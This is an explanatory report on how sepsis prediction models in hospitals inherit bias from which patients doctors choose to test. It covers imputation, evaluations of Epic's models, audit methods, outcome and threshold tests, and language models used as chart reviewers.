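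The hour of a white blood cell test was more informative about survival than the count, because doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am except for sick patients. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one.

These models were deliberately simple. Each used one type of test and left out diagnoses and medications, which would explain some of what the timing predicted. They also predicted long-term survival, not sepsis. But when Agniel and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days, timing was a better predictor than the result for 80% of tests, an even larger share than for survival.

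Sepsis models can pick up the same kind of signal from whether a patient had a lactate test. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, studied emergency patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. In their training group, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of patients with sepsis. Predicting sepsis for everyone with a lactate test, whatever the result, would therefore have a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 51% and an AUC of 0.75. The testing rates differ partly because the researchers added some patients who met the SEP-1 criteria, which count a high lactate as a sign of organ failure.

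### Filling in missing values

Many kinds of model need a numerical value for every input, so developers fill in missing values, which is called imputation. The table uses invented numbers to show common methods for a patient without a creatinine test.

| Method | What the model receives | Risk for a less-tested group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 0.9 | More of its ill patients look healthy |
| Last known value | 0.9, from a visit last year | Old results hide new organ failure, and some patients have no earlier result |
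| Average of tested patients | 1.3 | The average may not fit patients whom doctors chose not to test |
| Estimate from the patient's other data | 1.1 | The estimate assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar data |
| Missing-value indicator | Any of these, plus a flag for "not tested" | The model can learn that "not tested" means "no sepsis" |

Some developers instead replace missing values with an impossible number. Prasad and colleagues describe an emergency department model by Delahanty and colleagues that used −9,999 because this performed better than other approaches. In a model made of decision trees, a single split can separate −9,999 from every real lactate value, so the number works like a flag for a missing result.

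Other tree-based models accept missing values directly. Typically, each tree sends patients without a value down whichever branch fits the labels better, so the model can also learn from the absence of a test. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's current model fills in missing values only for oxygen delivery, where it assumes the patient is breathing ordinary air.

Filling in a missing test result with the average for the patient's own group can be less accurate than using the overall average, as Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*. Developers who worry about unequal testing sometimes use the group average because they expect it to be more accurate.

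Suppose doctors test only the sickest patients in one group. The average creatinine is 1.6 among the group's tested patients and 1.3 among all tested patients, and either average could be used to fill in the missing values for the group's untested patients. If the untested patients' true average is 1.0, the group average is off by 0.6 and the overall average by 0.3. If it is 1.8, the group average is closer. The records don't include the untested patients' true average, so we can't tell which estimate is better.

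The better method depends on why the tests are missing. Jeanselme and colleagues describe three reasons. A group may have less access to care. Guidelines may base testing on symptoms that are typical of another group, as when women with heart failure have fatigue instead of chest pain. Or doctors may order a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

The researchers simulated each reason for missing values with 100,000 majority-group patients and 1,000 minority-group patients, deleting half of one measurement's values for the affected patients. The choice of method for handling missing values barely changed the overall AUC. But when poor access was the cause, the minority group's AUC differed by more than 0.1 between filling in the overall average and filling in the group average. Adding missing-value indicators helped the minority group when missingness depended on the measurement itself,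 but hurt it when the cause was poor access.

They then used real data from 36,296 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III to predict death within seven days from the first day's laboratory results. Death is less open to misdiagnosis than sepsis, so this mostly separates the effect of missing inputs from the effect of wrong labels. Patients who died averaged 7.6 test orders on the first day, compared with 5.7 for survivors. Black patients, women and publicly insured patients had fewer orders than others but about as many different tests, so their latest results were often older.

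Adding indicators of which values were missing to one imputation method raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.785, so the pattern of testing helped to predict death. The fairness results depended heavily on the imputation method. Jeanselme and colleagues considered a hospital that could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest scores. When missing values were filled in with the overall average, the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among other patients, but with group averages it missed a larger share. The two methods had almost the same AUC across all patients, at 0.745 and 0.744.

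No method was best for every group. The method with the smallest AUC gap between Black patients and others had the largest gap between insurance groups. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so the number of Black patients who died was probably small and the exact gaps are uncertain. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend that developers try several methods and report how the fairness results change.

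More elaborate imputation does not necessarily remove information about which tests doctors ordered. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), a separate neural network filled in missing values for 39 blood measurements, but some of this information still reached the model that made the predictions.

### Scoring a sepsis model before doctors act

If a sepsis model relies on doctors' suspicion, it should do worse on data from before they acted. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on the first version of Epic's model, released in 2018, which used antibiotics as an input. They studied 77,582 adult hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis under the CDC or SEP-1 criteria. They excluded patients who met the criteria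 or received treatment before their first vital signs.

The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times: the end of the stay, the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, if that came earlier. The last two columns of the table use the hospital's alert threshold of 6.

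| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than chance when Kamran and colleagues counted only its scores from before the first order. When they looked at each type of order separately, the AUC was 0.61 for scores from before a fluid order and 0.53 for scores from before a blood culture order.

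The timing matters because doctors usually act before a patient meets the formal criteria. In 84.8% of the septic stays, at least one of the orders came first. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model can therefore predict sepsis hours before its recorded onset but after the doctor has already acted.

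Reliance on orders explains only part of the drop. The model also had less data for earlier predictions, since the median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first order that suggested sepsis and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues compared Epic's model with a simple one that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. The simple model's AUC fell by 9 points, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 15. Much of the Epic model's loss therefore probably came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, and the remaining 6 points are a rough estimate of the effect of relying on orders.

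Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUC. Septic patients typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, by which time the model had produced about 15 scores. A typical non-septic stay lasted 86 hours, enough for about 260 scores, and the highest of 260 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15. If non-septic patients' scores were counted over their whole stays, this would lower the AUC even for a useful model, which could help explain a result slightly below 0.5.

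Epic responded that hospitals using the same model in different workflows had reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*. The model could help patients even if it mostly reflects what doctors already suspect, for example if an alert speeds up treatment that a doctor has ordered but nobody has yet given.

### What later evaluations found

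Results from other evaluations of the first model vary widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies, covering 922,754 patients or visits, and gives an average AUC of 0.65. Published AUCs range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

The second version of the model did much better on a similar test. Wong and colleagues measured its AUC at four American health systems, first using scores from before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, then using only those from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. At the University of Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues had tested the first version, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.80. At the other three systems, it ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 with the first set of scores and from 0.82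 to 0.90 with the second.

Dutta and colleagues applied the same idea at Mass General Brigham and got less uniform results. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before a culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The second version may therefore still depend on information that arrives around the time of a lactate order.

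The two versions' results are not directly comparable. Kamran and colleagues studied only patients admitted to hospital, while the later studies included people sent home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to recognize as not septic. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The second version still performed better than the first when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients.

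None of these tests can show how a model scores patients whose sepsis doctors never suspected, because the records label those patients as not septic and a low score counts as correct.

### Models that need fewer orders

A model can rely less on clinicians' suspicion if it uses only inputs that nearly every patient has. Prasad and colleagues built a model from age, sex and the vital signs that nurses measure at triage, with no laboratory tests. They trained it on 1,164 patients and tested it on 499 others from the same hospital, where its AUC was 0.77. At four hospitals in a later period, the AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79.

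Adding whether the patient had a major chronic illness and the answers to three yes-or-no questions raised the AUC to 0.83 in the first test and 0.78 to 0.83 in the later ones. The questions were whether the patient had fatigue or confusion, whether anyone had raised a concern before arrival about bacterial infection, and whether the patient had a combination of symptoms typical of bacterial infection. Reviewers answered the questions from the triage notes and the clinicians' first notes, so busy staff might answer them less reliably.

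The researchers found no significant association between the second model's errors and race, ethnicity or sex. Their later sample had only 784 patients, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. The labels came from criteria that require a blood culture, so the check could not show whether doctors missed sepsis more often in some groups. Triage measurements can also be biased. For example, pulse oximeters are less accurate in patients with darker skin.

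Another approach keeps laboratory results but limits how much the model can learn from their absence. Chaganti and colleagues dropped inputs that were missing much more often in one label group than in the other. They also kept only patients who had at least half of the laboratory and vital-sign values, which left 82% of the patients labeled septic but only 43% of those labeled not septic. This requirement removed many of the patients whom doctors had tested least, and it would have removed Beth, who had no blood tests.

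Creatinine and platelets, two of the three most important inputs in the Sepsis-3 version of their model, are also part of the SOFA score, so chronic illness can cause errors in the model's predictions as well as in the labels. The best version of the model had a specificity of 80% overall, but 48% for patients with kidney disease and 53% for those with bleeding or clotting disorders. A group with more kidney disease could therefore have more false alarms and still get no alerts for septic patients who weren't tested.

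Routine results can help before anyone suspects an infection. Chaganti and colleagues report that their model identified 88% of the septic patients whose culture order came late but within 24 hours. Those patients all eventually had a culture, so this does not show how the model would score patients who never had one.

### A patient whom nobody suspects

When doctors miss a case of sepsis, the patient's record can lack both the sepsis label and the inputs that would raise the model's score. In an invented example of both problems, two groups each have 1,000 patients with identical vital signs, and 200 in each group have sepsis. A model uses the vital signs and whether a doctor ordered tests to predict sepsis.

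| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 500 | 400 |
| Septic patients tested and labeled | 150 | 120 |
| Septic patients not tested | 50 | 80 |
| Learned risk for tested patients | 30% | 30% |
| Learned risk for untested patients | 0% | 0% |
| Sensitivity according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The model sends alerts for all the tested patients and none of the others. The true risk among the untested patients is 10% in group 0 and 13% in group 1, but all their labels are negative, so the model learns to predict zero risk for them. It misses more septic patients in group 1 even though it has no information about patients' groups. Removing race and everything correlated with it would not help, because the lack of a test order is enough to lower a patient's score.

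An evaluation based on the labels would overstate the value of the test order as an input. The model's AUC would be 0.82 when measured against the labels, but 0.64 if the evaluators knew who really had sepsis. Without the order, the model would give all 2,000 patients the same risk of 13.5%, and its AUC would be 0.5. Removing the order would make the ranking worse overall, because doctors' orders carry real information, but it would also raise the scores of untested septic patients from zero to 13.5%.

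A low score can discourage clinicians from ordering the tests that would correct it. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock". They describe it as a theoretical risk and did not measure how often it happens.

Real models are less extreme than the one in the example. Some patients who are untested when the model scores them are cultured later and labeled septic, so the model learns a risk above zero for untested patients. Vital signs can also raise a score without any test. The problem should be smallest for tests that most patients have, such as blood counts, which only 11% of the non-septic patients in Prasad and colleagues' training data lacked. It should be greatest for lactate tests, cultures and antibiotics, which doctors order more selectively. Even so, Epic's second version depends on a blood count early in a visit, since hospitals disregard its first-hour scores for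 patients without one.

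## Checking a model when untested patients have no known answer

Hospitals and researchers usually check a model for bias by calculating its sensitivity, false-alarm rate or AUC separately for each patient group. If the labels count untested patients as not septic, this check is circular, because it compares the model's alerts with the same labels from which the model learned to underrate those patients. When the model misses a septic patient who was never tested, the check counts the miss as a correct result.

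In the table, each group has 10,000 patients, of whom 600 have sepsis. The records label 540 of these cases in group 0 and 450 in group 1. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the labeled cases but only 30% of the unlabeled ones, which have fewer test results to raise their scores.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled septic patients | 540 | 450 |
| Labeled septic patients flagged | 432 | 360 |
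| Unlabeled septic patients | 60 | 150 |
| Unlabeled septic patients flagged | 18 | 45 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 67.5% |

The audit shows no gap between the groups, although the model misses 150 septic patients in group 0 and 195 in group 1. The auditors would also count flagged septic patients without a label as false alarms, 18 in group 0 and 45 in group 1. If the model flags 940 of the 9,400 patients without sepsis in each group, its positive predictive value appears to be 31% in group 0 and 27% in group 1, when the true figures are 32% and 30%. A hospital that responded by raising the alert threshold for group 1 would miss even more of that group's sepsis.

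*KAISEN* (2026), which treats clinical audits as measuring instruments, gives three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for a disparity to show. Unequal testing is a fourth possible explanation. Prasad and colleagues acknowledged a similar possibility in the audit of their triage model, because the data behind their sepsis criteria might be biased.

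An auditor can't calculate true sensitivity from the records alone, because they don't include how many septic patients have no label or what share of those patients the model flags.

### Dropping or guessing the missing labels

Leaving untested patients out of the audit doesn't help. Every labeled case in the example had a test, so the measured sensitivity would still be 80% in both groups.

Training a model only on tested patients can reverse the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) gives the example of a hiring manager who sets a higher bar for African American applicants. The African American applicants who are hired are unusually strong, so an algorithm trained on the performance of hired people overestimates African American applicants in general. Similarly, if doctors test only the most obviously ill patients in one group, a model trained on tested patients can overestimate that group's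 risk.

Another option is to predict the missing labels. The audit then uses the true label where there is one and a model's prediction elsewhere. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes how errors in those predictions distort the measured disparity.

A model trained only on tested patients can greatly overestimate risk in untested ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied testing for blocked heart arteries in 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. They trained a model on tested patients and applied it to everyone. In the data set aside for checking, 266 tests were positive. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would find another 2,738, which they considered implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's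 electrical activity. Adding ECGs to the model lowered the predicted risk of every patient in the highest-risk untested group.

### Reading the charts of untested patients

Physicians can review a random sample of charts, including those of patients without a culture, and judge who had sepsis. If they read one in 20 of the charts without a culture, each missed case they find represents about 20 missed cases. The method assumes that reviewers recognize sepsis equally well in every group's charts.

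The German study of coding in ten hospitals, *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, used this approach. The researchers took a random sample of 1,200 admissions from each hospital that included extra likely sepsis cases, and weighted the results to represent all admissions. In a trial run, reviewers at the same hospital agreed closely on Sepsis-3, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But in 6.5% of admissions, the chart lacked enough information to judge whether the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. If charts are incomplete more often in a less-tested group, the review will miss more of that group's sepsis.

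Missed cases are also rare, so reviewers have to read many charts to find them. In the example, 0.6% of unlabeled patients in group 0 and 1.6% in group 1 have sepsis. Reviewers would need to read about 2,000 charts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Sampling charts by category reduces the number that need review. *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* describes a study at one German hospital that needed about 139 septic patients and expected sepsis in 2.3% of admissions. A simple random sample would have required about 6,000 charts. The researchers instead grouped admissions by length of stay and need for intensive care, then sampled equal numbers from each group, for a total of 1,120 charts. Both German studies covered only admitted patients, so they could not find sepsis in anyone the emergency department had sent home.

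Statistical methods can also make estimates from a small chart review more precise. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a small sample of patients whose true condition is known with a much larger set of unlabeled records. The reviewed charts show how patients' data relate to true sepsis, and the unlabeled records show how those data are distributed in each group. The reviewed charts must still include patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis.

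Many chart reviews leave out untested patients. In a Hong Kong study, *A surveillance method to identify patients with sepsis from electronic health records*, clinicians read the charts of 245 patients whom a record-based rule had classed as septic and 245 it had classed as having an infection without sepsis. The sample did not include patients in whom the rule found no infection.

### Testing a random sample

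A hospital could choose untested patients at random and offer them blood tests, so that a doctor's suspicion would no longer determine who had a result. UK Biobank did something close to this by testing the blood of all its volunteers. The method assumes that patients in each group are equally willing to take part, or that those who refuse are as ill as those who accept.

Random testing works less well for sepsis than for diabetes or anemia. A metabolic panel and blood count would reveal unrecorded organ trouble, but they can't show that an infection caused it. Cultures would produce many false positives compared with true ones because so few untested patients have sepsis. If 30 of 2,000 untested patients were septic, cultures might grow germs from 20 of them. If skin germs contaminated 2% of the other 1,970 samples, about 39 would be false positives. Physicians would still have to judge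 each case, but with results from the same tests for every patient.

### What happens to untested patients later

Untested patients who had the disease should do worse afterwards than untested patients who didn't. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this to check whether doctors had been right to leave high-risk patients untested. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage in the 30 days after each visit. These events occurred in 1.1% of all eligible untested patients but in 15.6% of the small number with the highest predicted risk. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider a test when the risk reaches 2%.

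Some of these patients might have gone untested because they were too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked only at patients without an ECG, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the high-risk patients in this group, 4.3% still had one of these events. The true rate could be higher because the researchers could count only events treated within the same health system, except for deaths.

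For sepsis, the equivalent events would be death, a return visit, organ failure or a transfer to intensive care. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*, a study of patients seen by general practitioners, reports that 22 of the 158 patients not initially referred to an emergency department were admitted to hospital within 72 hours.

When a patient is admitted soon after leaving an emergency department, or moved to intensive care soon after admission to an ordinary ward, it usually does not mean that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, examined 191 patients admitted within 72 hours of leaving an emergency department and 97 moved to intensive care within a day of admission to an ordinary ward. Physicians found a missed opportunity to diagnose some condition, not necessarily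 sepsis, in 39 of the 288 cases (13.5%).

This makes differences between groups hard to see. Suppose that 20% of the unlabeled septic patients in the first example die or return within 30 days, compared with 1% of patients without sepsis. The rate among all unlabeled patients would be 1.1% in group 0 and 1.3% in group 1. If the rate for patients without sepsis were only 0.8% in group 1, perhaps because more of them return to other hospitals, the two groups would have the same overall rate. Looking only at patients with a high predicted risk, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did, reduces this problem.

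### Comparing clinicians who test at different rates

Some clinicians order more tests than others, and chance largely determines which ones are on duty when a patient arrives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this as a natural experiment, comparing shifts with high and low rates of testing for heart disease and adjusting for the hour, day and time of year. A high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts with the highest testing rates and 16.8% on those with the lowest.

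Extra testing had no detectable effect on patients' health overall, but among the fifth with the highest predicted risk, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points (about a third) lower on the shifts that tested most. This comparison relies on shifts receiving similar patients and affecting their long-term health only through testing. Patients' age, sex, race and income did not differ significantly between shifts. The comparison provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would test.

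An auditor could use the same variation to estimate how much sepsis doctors miss in each group. In an invented example, two emergency teams each see 1,000 randomly assigned patients from group 1. The first team takes cultures from 100 of them and finds 30 septic patients. The second takes cultures from 150 and finds 36. The second team therefore finds 6 more cases with 50 more cultures, a yield of 12%. If 50 additional cultures in group 0 led to only 2 more cases, a yield of 4%, doctors would appear to need stronger evidence before testing patients in group 1 than in group 0.

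This reasoning assumes that the second team would test everyone the first team would, plus others. It fails if the teams differ in how well they recognize sepsis, because the second team may test different patients.

Economists have used similar comparisons to estimate outcomes that nobody observed. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied bail decisions in courts that assigned judges largely by chance. In a hospital, an auditor could plot the number of septic patients each team finds against its testing rate, then extend the trend to an imaginary team that tests everyone to estimate the group's total number of cases, including unlabeled ones. But emergency doctors take cultures from only about a tenth of patients, so the trend would have to extend far beyond the data.

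### Comparing how often tests find disease

If tests find disease more often in one group than in another, doctors may be waiting for stronger evidence before testing that group. Comparing the results of decisions in this way is called an outcome test. *Racial and ethnic differences in COVID-19 infection and vaccine uptake* reports the share of COVID-19 tests that were positive at emergency departments in southeast Michigan: 20.9% for Hispanic patients, 13.5% for Black patients and 9.8% for White patients. An outcome test would suggest that doctors undertested Hispanic and Black patients.

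That conclusion could be wrong, because average yield can differ even when doctors apply the same standard to everyone. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (Pierson, 2020) gives an example in which doctors test everyone with more than a 10% chance of having COVID-19. Patients without symptoms have a 5% chance, so doctors don't test them. Among patients with symptoms, the chance is 50% for White patients and 75% for Black patients, so the same threshold produces yields of 50% and 75%.

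Yields can also be equal when doctors use different testing thresholds for each group. Suppose half of White patients have a 15% risk and half have a 65% risk, and doctors test them all. The yield is 40%. Half of Black patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, and doctors test only those at 40%. Their yield is also 40%, even though doctors skip Black patients at 20% risk and test White patients at 15%.

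Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The average yield covers everyone tested, but a doctor's threshold shows only in the patients who barely qualified for a test. Similarly, testing in the heart study appeared cost-effective when judged by the average yield, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Threshold tests try to estimate the doctors' threshold itself. Pierson's version assumes that each group in each county has its own distribution of risk *p* and that people get tested if their risk exceeds a threshold *z*. Two quantities then follow:

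testing rate = P(p > z)

yield = E(p | p > z)

The model treats the testing rate as the share of people whose risk is above the testing threshold, and the positive rate as the average risk of those people. It is fitted by finding the risk distributions and thresholds that best match the numbers of residents, tests and positive results. In data from Indiana up to August 2020, the estimated thresholds were generally higher for Black and Hispanic residents than for White residents of the same county. The typical county had recorded ethnicity for only about half of its tests, but the result held under three ways of handling the missing records.

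Gaebler and Goel (2024) object in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the results of threshold tests depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. For each group in a county, the data give only a testing rate and a yield, but the model has to estimate three numbers, a threshold and two that describe the distribution. Different combinations of the three can therefore fit the same data.

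Their alternative uses both the testing rate and the yield. If doctors test one group less often and those tests find disease more often, the group must face a higher threshold, provided that the share of patients at each level of risk who belong to that group either only rises or only falls as risk rises.

A group with a lower testing rate and a higher yield must face a higher testing threshold than the other group. Suppose its threshold were the same or lower. If its patients were sicker overall, doctors would test at least as large a share of them. If its patients were healthier overall, tests would find disease no more often than in the other group. Either way, the group couldn't have both a lower testing rate and a higher yield.

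The condition can fail if risk is easier to judge in one group than in the other. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies the same 50% threshold to both groups. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops, but they did not check medical data.

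In the MIMIC-IV data, doctors took cultures less often from Black patients than from White patients, which meets the first half of the test. The second half requires the yield, which is the share of cultured patients who truly had sepsis. Positive cultures are a poor measure of yield because many septic patients have negative cultures. Sepsis-3 labels could make the yield look too high in a group with more chronic kidney disease.

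Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend threshold tests for checking whether doctors undertest the higher-risk group. In their simulations, this kind of undertesting damaged a model's ranking the most. They consider detecting undertesting an open problem when the same symptoms indicate different risks in different groups. Threshold tests also can't show which group's threshold is right, so they can't show whether doctors test one group too little or the other too much.

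### Language models as chart reviewers

Physicians in the study by Marks and colleagues took a median of 5 minutes per case. At that speed, reading 2,000 charts for each of two groups would take about 330 hours. The researchers tested whether six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all available in March 2026, could do the first round of reading.

For patients who returned within 72 hours, Claude Sonnet 4 identified 86% of the missed diagnoses but wrongly flagged 44% of the other cases. GPT-5 mini identified 43% and wrongly flagged 17%. GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians most often and Claude Sonnet 4 least often, probably because physicians found no missed diagnosis in most cases. Agreement with physicians is therefore a poor way to choose a model for finding missed sepsis.

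Language models would have a harder task among ordinary untested patients, because fewer of them have a missed diagnosis. Group 1 in the first example has 9,550 unlabeled patients, 150 of them septic. At Claude Sonnet 4's error rates, a model would select about 4,270 charts, including those of 129 septic patients. Physicians would have to read about 33 charts to find each missed case.

It is also hard to check whether language models work equally well for different groups. Only 27 of the 288 patients in the study by Marks and colleagues were Black. At the overall rate, about four of them would have had a missed diagnosis, too few for a useful comparison.

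Work on sepsis itself has focused on patients whom doctors or software already suspected of having it. *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infection. A physician checked the results on 303 notes.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes how researchers in San Diego added a language model to a sepsis alert to reduce false alarms. Two physicians then reviewed the alerts that the labels had counted as false. In the first example, this kind of review could find the 18 and 45 unlabeled septic patients the model flagged, but not the 42 and 105 it didn't flag.

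The notes may have the same gap as the test results. A doctor who suspects sepsis is likely to ask about chills and write down the color of the patient's skin. Beth's doctor, who suspected dehydration, might have recorded only that she was confused and had been drinking too little. A language model or physician reading the notes could not find signs of infection that nobody wrote down. Even doctors who recognize sepsis may not name it. Across the ten German hospitals, the share of septic patients whose charts named sepsis ranged from 29% to 71.7%.

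A hospital that tested a random sample of patients could measure this gap. Physicians would use the test results to decide who had sepsis, and a language model would read only the notes written before those results arrived. If the model identified a smaller share of the septic patients in one group than in others, its chart reviews would undercount that group's missed cases.

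## How sepsis tools in hospitals perform by patient group

Nearly all comparisons of sepsis tools across patient groups use record-based labels, which count septic patients whom nobody tested as free of sepsis. These comparisons can still show how often each group's visits are labeled as sepsis, how well a tool ranks the labeled patients, and how many alerts each group would get. Most of the evidence concerns Epic's sepsis model, which Dutta and colleagues describe as perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care.

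### Epic's first model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Wong, Otles and others then tested the model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of septic admissions, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

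*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports these figures alongside results from nine other hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals where about 12% of admissions involved sepsis, and best at two where fewer than 5% did. The same pattern appears across patient groups within a hospital.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. More than half of the patients were Hispanic and 30% were Black. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours before onset, and only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. Half of the septic patients with an alert had already met the sepsis criteria when it appeared. Ostermayer and colleagues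 suspected that the racial makeup of their patients affected the alert's accuracy but did not report accuracy by race.

Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organizations still used this version.

### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic replaced the model with a version that each hospital can fine-tune using its own past records. Wong and colleagues, who reported its use in 731 hospitals, evaluated it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had tuned the model before switching to it. They identified sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria and counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria.

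| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals studied | 1 academic | 1 academic | 6 academic and community | 1 safety-net |
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of septic visits | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
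| Flagged visits that were septic | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where more sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict because those patients already have other serious illnesses.

The thresholds differ too much for a hospital to copy one from elsewhere. A score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan, but at Emory the threshold that catches 60% of septic visits is well above 30.

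These figures treat each visit as a single prediction, but staff may see repeated alerts for the same patient as the software updates its score. When the researchers counted every score, only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one such case.

Tuning fits the model to local testing habits as well as local patients. If a hospital's doctors have taken fewer cultures from one group than from equally ill patients in another, its records contain too few sepsis labels for that group, and tuning makes the model predict fewer cases in that group.

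### The first-hour blood count rule

Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores during the first hour of a visit if the patient has no complete blood count result yet, because it found those scores varied too much. Patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues excluded them from the evaluation, which removed 30.1% of septic visits at Michigan, 20.0% at MetroHealth, 15.4% in Oregon and 9.8% at Emory.

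The 60% sensitivity in the table applies only to the remaining visits, not to all septic patients. Counting the excluded visits as missed lowers sensitivity to 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699), 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. The harm to patients is probably smaller than this drop suggests, because doctors usually already suspect infection in patients who meet the criteria within an hour.

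Under the rule, a usable early score also depends on how quickly staff order, draw and analyze a blood sample. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were 2.0 percentage points less likely to have a blood count than matched White patients. They measured whether patients had the test at any point, so they can't tell whether the first blood count also came later for Black patients. Wong and colleagues report the exclusions by health system, not by race. A hospital could use its own records to compare the time from arrival to the first blood count result in each group.

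### Audits by race, sex and age

Wong and colleagues also compared the sepsis rate, the second version's typical score and its AUC across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely followed each group's sepsis rate, with no large exceptions. The figures are in the article's supplementary tables.

Dutta and colleagues published their group results in full. Their hospitals ran the model without showing staff its scores, so alerts could not influence the labels. Using Sepsis-3 labels, the AUC was 0.92 for Black and Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.88 for White patients and 0.89 for others. It was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men.

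*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives more detail for three hospitals near Boston. These hospitals also ran the model silently, without tuning it, and the researchers set the threshold at 25, as Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many visits the software would have flagged.

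| | Labeled septic | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged visits that were septic | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.9% | 0.84 | 63.1% | 14.3% | 17% |
| Asian | 2.9% | 0.85 | 59.1% | 13.2% | 13% |
| Black | 1.9% | 0.89 | 59.7% | 16.3% | 7% |
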